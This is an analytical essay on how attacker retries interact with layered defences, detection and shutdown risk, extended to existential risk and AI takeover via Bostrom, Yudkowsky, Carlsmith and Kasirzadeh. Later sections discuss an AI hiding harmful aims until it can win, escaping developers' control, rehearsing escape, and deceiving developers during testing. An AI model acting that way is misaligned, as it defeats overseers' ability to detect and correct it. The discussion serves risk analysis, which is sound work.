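If each defence fails 43% of the time, ten defences keep the chance of a breach near 0.1% over five attempts. Keeping it there over a million attempts takes 25 defences, so 15 more defences offset a 200,000-fold increase in attempts.

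In the delay model, each defence works by keeping the attacker busy long enough for someone to notice him, so none has to stop him outright. If defenders detect intruders at a rate λ and an attacker needs time τ to get past each defence, he gets past all *n* unnoticed with probability e^(−λτ*n*). When λτ is 1, he gets past ten defences unnoticed about once in 22,000 tries. If he uses an AI agent that works twice as fast and the defenders don't speed up, he succeeds about once in 150 tries, and the defenders need 20 defences to bring the odds back to once in 22,000. If both sides speed up equally, the odds for each try stay the same, but the attacker can make more tries each month.

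The last model combines the two and covers attackers who learn. An attacker keeps trying a defence until he breaks it, and it then stays broken for him. Each failure carries a probability *d* that the defender detects him, removes him and repairs everything he broke. Breaking *n* defences takes *n*(1 − *f*)/*f* failures on average, so Lohn puts the chance that one attacker gets through undetected at

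P(undetected) = (1 − *d*)^(*n*(1 − *f*)/*f*)

His example has 15 defences, each of which takes 20 attempts to break on average, and a 5% chance of detection per attempt. An attacker fails about 285 times before getting through all 15. If 100,000 such attackers try, the chance that even one succeeds is less than 5%.

That figure is too optimistic because the formula assumes every attacker needs exactly the average number of attempts. In practice some need fewer, and they are the most likely to escape detection. The shutdown formula, with *f* in place of *p* and *d* in place of *h*, gives the exact chance of getting past one defence before detection, which is 51%. An attacker's chance of getting past all 15 is about 4.5 in 100,000, so a target facing 100,000 attackers should expect four or five breaches, and the chance of at least one is about 99%.

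The main lesson still holds after the correction, since 22 defences instead of 15 would bring the chance of a breach back below 5%. Lohn finds that doubling the number of defences, the attempts needed to break each one, or the detection rate would have much the same effect, but in the exact calculation doubling the number of defences helps most. It cuts the chance of a breach to about 0.02%, while doubling either of the others leaves it at around 1%.

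Independent layers of defense are hard to add, however. Two security products that rely on the same list of known attacks will often miss the same intruder, so using both protects little better than using one.

The model also covers only one target, and it assumes that attackers don't share what they learn. A 5% chance of a breach is reassuring for one company, but across 1,000 companies with the same protection it means about 50 breaches. Lohn acknowledges that the model omits a benefit to defenders, since a password change or patch made in response to one attacker may also stop others. Between organisations, that benefit depends on how quickly and widely warnings and patches spread, which the field studies measure.

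### What each defence changes

The same measure can have very different effects on a campaign depending on whom it reaches.

| Measure | Effect on the campaign | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arresting the operator, closing his accounts, taking down his servers | Raises shutdown risk | He may start again, unless he is in prison |
| Identifying a campaign's other addresses from one report | Raises shutdown risk and lowers success everywhere | Victims may come first |
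| Automatic software updates, browser warnings, filters at large email providers | Lowers success at many targets at once | Uneven coverage and delay |
| Refusals by a model provider | Lowers success at every target | Other models remain available |
| Reporting buttons and deletion of reported emails | Protects colleagues of the person who reports | Little effect elsewhere unless the company shares the report |
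| Two-step logins, separated networks, extra layers of defence | Protects one target | The attacker moves on |

Measures that protect one target are still the best choice for an organisation that can't tolerate a single breach, such as a power company. They also protect against a whole campaign if nearly everyone adopts them. If every firewall had required a second login step, the thieves' common passwords would have failed everywhere. Until adoption is that wide, each organisation that strengthens its defences leaves the others making up a larger share of the attacker's successes.

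Raising attackers' risk of being shut down helps organisations that can't defend themselves well, but a company has little selfish reason to contribute, because it has to handle the report while most of the benefit goes to the attacker's next targets. Some security companies share findings anyway, as Unit 42 did with the other members of the Cyber Threat Alliance, an industry group. For large employers, the work of handling reports may not be the main obstacle. In the company that Lain and colleagues studied, more than 21,000 people could report emails, but software sorted the reports first, and staff had to examine only about one and a half emails a day by hand.

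## Harms that allow only one attempt

Warnings and patches limit how many tries an attacker gets, but some attackers have only one to begin with. A spy may want a single minister's files, and a failed attempt may put that minister on guard permanently. An AI system that its developers catch misbehaving may never get to act again. The reassuring argument is much stronger for attackers like these than for phishing gangs.

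### Stakes at a target and stakes of a campaign

"High stakes" can refer to what a single target loses if an attempt on it succeeds, or to what everyone affected loses if the whole campaign reaches its goal. A ransomware attack may bankrupt a small firm, so the stakes for that firm are very high, but a campaign that bankrupted ten such firms would have little effect on the economy.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts risks by how many people they affect (one person, a local group or all of humanity) and by severity. He calls a risk endurable if the victims can recover or find ways of coping, and terminal if it kills them or cripples them permanently. An existential risk is both global and terminal. The same event can be terminal for some people but endurable for humanity. Bostrom writes that a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not be an existential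 risk, but it might be a terminal one for the cities it hit.

The number of tries an attacker gets depends on what else would serve his goal and on what he loses by failing. Neither kind of stakes determines this, because both describe the effects of success, and retries happen only after failures. The two factors give four cases.

| Case | Example | Do other targets supply retries? |
| --- | --- | --- |
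| Any victim will do | Fraud against a bank's customers | Yes |
| The attacker wants one named victim | A spy after one minister's files | No, though there may be other routes to the same victim |
| One success anywhere harms everyone | Release of an engineered pandemic virus | Yes for attackers, while society gets no second chance |
| A failure costs the agent its freedom to act | An AI system that its developers would shut down | Hardly, because the agent can't get to the next target |

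The reassuring argument fails when any victim will do, for the reasons already given. But few goals leave the choice of target completely open. An attacker who would accept any of ten power grids has at most ten tries. If each try has a 1% chance of success, his chance of at least one success is about 9.6%, compared with 1% if he must hit one particular grid and about 95% if he can try 300 firms.

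An attacker who wants one named victim can retry only against that target. He may get several tries, as did the spy who could write to any of a ministry's employees. Even when the stakes are high, he loses the chance of a second try only if the first failure alerts the victim or closes the way in. In that case, planning matters a great deal, because he can't make up for a mistake by moving on to other victims.

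### When one success harms everyone

Bostrom fears that a "tyrant, terrorist, or lunatic" might one day create a doomsday virus. The virus would spread from wherever its maker released it and affect people everywhere, so every group that might try to make one, and every place where someone could do so, adds to the number of attempts.

A defence that prevents most fraud can be inadequate when a single success would harm everyone. Suppose 1,000 independent attempts each have a 1% chance of success. If they are frauds, about ten people lose money and defenders have prevented 99% of the harm. If one success is enough to harm everyone, the same defence almost certainly fails, because the chance that all 1,000 attempts fail is about 1 in 23,000. To keep the overall risk below 5%, defenders would have to hold each attempt's chance of success below about 1 in 19,500. With 100 attempts, the limit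 would be about 1 in 1,950.

Real attempts are probably less independent than this. If one group makes all of them, arresting its members ends the attempts, but a thousand separate groups would continue after any one arrest. Many attempts may also fail for the same reason, such as a step that only a few laboratories can perform. Anyone who succeeds also harms himself, which should deter most people with ordinary motives. An agent's poor planning would also lower each attempt's chance of success. But society can't rely on a low success rate without knowing how many people are trying.

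Failed attempts can also give society a chance to learn. Police who catch a terrorist partway through an attempt learn his method and the security gaps he used, but a group that gives up quietly reveals nothing and may keep its notes.

### When a failure ends the agent's freedom to act

A bank clerk who is caught trying to steal from one customer's account loses his job, and with it his access to every other account, even if the bank has a million customers.

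If the shutdown risk is so high that every failure ends the campaign, the attacker's chance of success is that of a single attempt. More generally, with a shutdown risk of *h* per failure, an unlimited supply of targets can multiply that chance by at most 1/*h*. For example, if half of all failures lead to shutdown, an attacker with a 1% success rate per target has just under a 2% chance of success even with unlimited targets.

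An agent's makers can put it in this position by withdrawing its access everywhere after one detected attempt. If they stop only the copy that misbehaved, the other copies can still try. A fraudster who can open a new account after each ban isn't in this position either. The fourth case therefore depends less on the harm than on who controls the agent and how thoroughly they respond.

### Bostrom on trial and error

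Writers on existential risk often say that there will be no second chance, usually meaning one for humanity. Bostrom argues that people can't manage existential risks by trial and error, because "there is no opportunity to learn from errors." He contrasts these risks with disasters such as Chernobyl, epidemics and the world wars, which happened often enough for societies to form habits and institutions for dealing with them. Existential risks require foresight and a willingness to pay for prevention before anything has gone wrong.

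People trying to prevent a catastrophe that humanity couldn't recover from have no second chance if they fail, but someone trying to cause one can fail and try again. For example, a person whose first attempt to make a doomsday virus fails can make another.

Bostrom thinks people can learn about some of these risks indirectly. Small meteors have helped scientists estimate how often a species-destroying one would strike, although he thinks most of the serious risks have no such milder version. His example of the first man-made existential risk, the first test of an atomic bomb, allowed only one attempt. There was some concern beforehand that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as a risk because people have to decide based on what they know at the time.

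### Yudkowsky on the first critical try

The phrase "first critical try" is used in a debate about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that humanity has to solve this problem the first time it runs a system intelligent enough to kill everyone. Researchers can learn from the failures of weaker systems, which people survive, but not from the worst errors of a system that powerful. If people could go back four years every time an AI destroyed the world, he writes, they would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked.

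Elsewhere in the essay, Yudkowsky imagines developers using a powerful AI for some act large enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. His deliberately exaggerated example is "burn all GPUs" (the chips that run AI). The AI would not get 1,000 failed tries at this, "because people will notice." It would have to apply what it had learned in cheap, safe training to a task it had never practised.

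So far this agrees with the reassuring argument, since an AI that could learn such a task only by failing at it would be unable to do it. Yudkowsky is not reassured, because he expects sufficiently intelligent systems to succeed without practice. He disagrees with the argument far more about premise 1, which says that agents depend on trial and error, than about whether the AI would get retries.

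He also expects an AI with harmful aims of its own to hide them until it is almost certain to win with its first open move. An AI that would lose everything by failing has good reason to wait. Its lack of retries then makes humanity's problem worse, because people get no early failures to learn from. An AI that planned badly might instead act too soon, fail and give developers a warning.

*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that, for at least some parts of a system's design, scientists will similarly have to rely on a theory of cognition that works on the first real attempt with high stakes.

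### Carlsmith on what the phrase means

*On first critical tries in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) separates several claims that the phrase "first critical try" combines. Any action is a critical try if it rests on an assumption whose falsehood would be disastrous. Drinking from a bottle of water is a critical try with respect to whether someone has poisoned it, and the drinker couldn't learn from the mistake. People don't worry about this because poisoning is so unlikely. A try whose failure would be final is therefore frightening only if failure is also reasonably likely.

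He adds that people can learn from failures short of catastrophe, for instance by catching an AI that tries to seize power. In his view, a core part of the worry is a separate claim, that people can't learn enough about the dangerous setting from safer ones. Someone can accept that a failure would be final and still reject that claim.

Carlsmith then asks when a first critical try would occur. He ties it to a "decisive strategic advantage", which AI systems have if they could kill or disempower all humans by trying. He distinguishes four forms of it:

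| Form of advantage | Who would have to try | Prospects for avoiding it, according to Carlsmith |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unilateral | One AI agent, without help from other AIs | Possible, and worth working towards |
| Coordination | Several agents that act together | Harder, because people may need some AIs to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | Several agents acting separately within a short period | Harder still, because cutting off contact between the agents isn't enough |
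| Long-term correlation | Several agents acting separately over a long period | Easier than short-term correlation, because people have time to respond |

The last two rows matter most for retries. If one agent escapes its developers' control and another does the same in a different country six months later, people may have dealt with the first by then, but they probably won't have if the gap is only a few days. Even when agents act separately, together they make many attempts on humanity. As with batches of phishing emails, the time between attempts determines whether people can learn from one in time to prevent the next.

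Carlsmith writes in a note that the ability to take over is a matter of degree. There may be no single moment when an AI gains a decisive advantage, only a series of systems, each more likely to succeed than the last. If ten successive systems had chances of 1%, 2% and so on up to 10%, and all ten tried, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 43%, assuming that no failure helped people stop the next attempt.

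An AI takeover therefore belongs to two of the four cases. One success by any system would harm everyone, and a system whose failed attempt is detected might lose its freedom to act. Even if each system has only one chance, humanity could face many attempts from a population of them.

One objection is that developers will have aligned many weaker systems before they build one that could take over, so aligning that system seems more like the last of many attempts than the first. Whether the earlier attempts help depends on how far their lessons apply to the more dangerous system, which is also the main question about rehearsal.

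### Rehearsing on easier targets

People sometimes get difficult things right the first time, and Carlsmith gives the moon landing as an example. They do this by first working in lower-stakes settings that are similar enough to the real one. An attacker with a single important target could practise on private copies of it or on easier victims. An agent that depends on trial and error could then make its mistakes before the real attempt, so a limit of one real attempt is less reassuring.

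Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and the agent succeeds at each 80% of the time. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how much the attack's success depends on the steps the attacker can't practise.

| Preparation | Chance of success at the real target |
| --- | --- |
| No rehearsal | 1.2% |
| Rehearsal raises all 20 steps to 95% | 36% |
| Rehearsal raises 15 steps to 95%, and five are peculiar to this target | 15% |
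| The same, but the target is alert and the five peculiar steps succeed half the time | 1.4% |

In the last row, five unfamiliar steps at an alert target cancel almost everything that the agent gained on the other 15.

An important organisation probably differs from an ordinary one at those five steps, for example because it has custom equipment, an active security team or staff who expect trouble. An attacker can build a good copy only of defences he already knows about. If the target is unique, he also has no second example to check the copy against, so he may discover his mistakes only during the real attempt. Persuasion has the same difficulty, because practising on strangers teaches a fraudster which messages work in general but not how a particular person will react.

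Success on one target can carry over poorly to others. The early version of Claude Mythos Preview finished one of AISI's simulated networks but never finished a second. AISI was testing the model, not helping it improve, so the result doesn't show what practice would have achieved. GPT-6.2 Astra's later success at a harder network suggests that a more capable agent may need less practice.

Each practice attempt on a real victim can also expose the method and warn the final target. Practising on private copies of the target avoids this but teaches the attacker nothing about how the real defenders respond. Rehearsal would be especially hard for an AI system planning to escape its developers' control, because the developers can see many of its actions and being caught rehearsing could set it back as much as being caught in a real attempt.

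Developers also test AI systems in settings where a failure does little damage. Yudkowsky doubts that the lessons will last, because some problems may appear only in highly intelligent systems and others may return after a first fix. His main example is an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its developers. An AI may also behave differently once it has a real opportunity to replace the people in charge, and developers can't safely create that opportunity in a test. Yudkowsky accepts that researchers could provoke some of these problems early, but they would have to foresee the right ones, produce them, and find solutions that still worked on a much more capable system.

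These are good reasons to expect some lessons to fail, but an AI would face a similar gap, since it would never have taken over a world before. Yudkowsky's pessimism requires the AI's skills to carry across that gap better than people's safety measures do. He argues that skills spread easily between tasks, so nobody can build a system that drives red cars but not blue ones. But two colours of car are much more alike than a practice environment and an alert opponent, so the analogy supports the general idea that skills transfer without showing how far.

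### Whether small harms can add up to a catastrophe

Many small harms might together cause a catastrophe that no single attempt could, but only if they are enormously numerous or interact so that the damage already done makes the next harm more serious. A thousand frauds do about a thousand times the damage of one, which is terrible for the victims but endurable for a country.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, contrasts decisive and accumulative catastrophes. In a decisive one, a superintelligent AI abruptly destroys humanity or its prospects. In an accumulative one, smaller disruptions gradually weaken the systems people depend on, until some event triggers a collapse from which society can't recover. She makes the best case that the two could interact.

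Her argument relies on four features of connected systems. A disturbance starts in one place, travels along connections such as supply chains and financial markets, grows as its effects feed back on one another, and may push the whole system past a threshold where it changes abruptly. She compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together can do irreversible damage.

She illustrates it with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals exploit household devices, governments watch their citizens, and automation has removed almost 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, people stop trusting official information, governments can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

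If Kasirzadeh is right, the reassuring argument leaves out an important kind of harm. Each successful fraud or act of manipulation adds a little damage, and the attacker loses little when one fails, so an agent that plans badly could still do a lot of damage by making enough attempts. Vredenburgh uses the same distinction in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* to argue that a model of AI risk by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne needs to include more ways a catastrophe could happen.

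Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak quickly disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread fast, but weak evidence that the damage would be permanent, because economies and supply chains largely recovered. She also writes that a modest disturbance could bring down a sufficiently fragile society, but the disturbance in her scenario is a simultaneous attack on three continents' power supplies, which would be a disaster even for a healthy society.

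Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that spare capacity, alternative suppliers and emergency procedures stop many failures from spreading, so anyone who predicts a cascade has to show which connections would carry the harm and why these barriers would fail. In models, linked networks can be more fragile than separate ones, but this doesn't establish that real infrastructure behaves the same way. Feedback can also dampen a disturbance. However, safeguards that look separate may fail together if they all need the same communications or power supply.

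Sienicki and Sienicki also separate the chance of a catastrophe from the chance of recovering from it:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − *Q*) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

Here *Q* is the probability that, after a catastrophe, humanity avoids extinction, permanent collapse and permanent loss of control over its future. They give no estimates, so the numbers in this example are invented. If the chance of a catastrophe is 10% and *Q* is 99%, the first term is 0.1%. If years of accumulated fraud, distrust and damage to institutions lower *Q* to 80%, the first term rises to 2%, even though catastrophes are no more likely. Weakening recovery is a more plausible role for small harms than causing the collapse themselves, but neither paper provides evidence that they weaken it by that much.

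The last term in the formula covers losses without any disaster. Bostrom called one version of this a "whimper", in which a highly advanced civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things people value. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which concerns existential risk from incremental AI development, places his whimper and Kasirzadeh's hypothesis among its forerunners. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that people could permanently lose influence over their future in this way, but point out that they would have to lose any realistic means of taking decisions back from machines, as well as handing them over.

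Slow harm, unlike Bostrom's sudden catastrophes, gives society time to notice a mistake and correct it. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may not use that time. The paper argues that harms from repeated everyday use of AI are hard to assess because no single event clearly breaks a rule, so they attract less attention than an imagined catastrophe. It presents its scenario as an illustration, not as evidence that every system develops this way. Frauds and break-ins should be easier to track than a slow loss of trust because each victim has something definite to report, although most people who receive a phishing email never report it.
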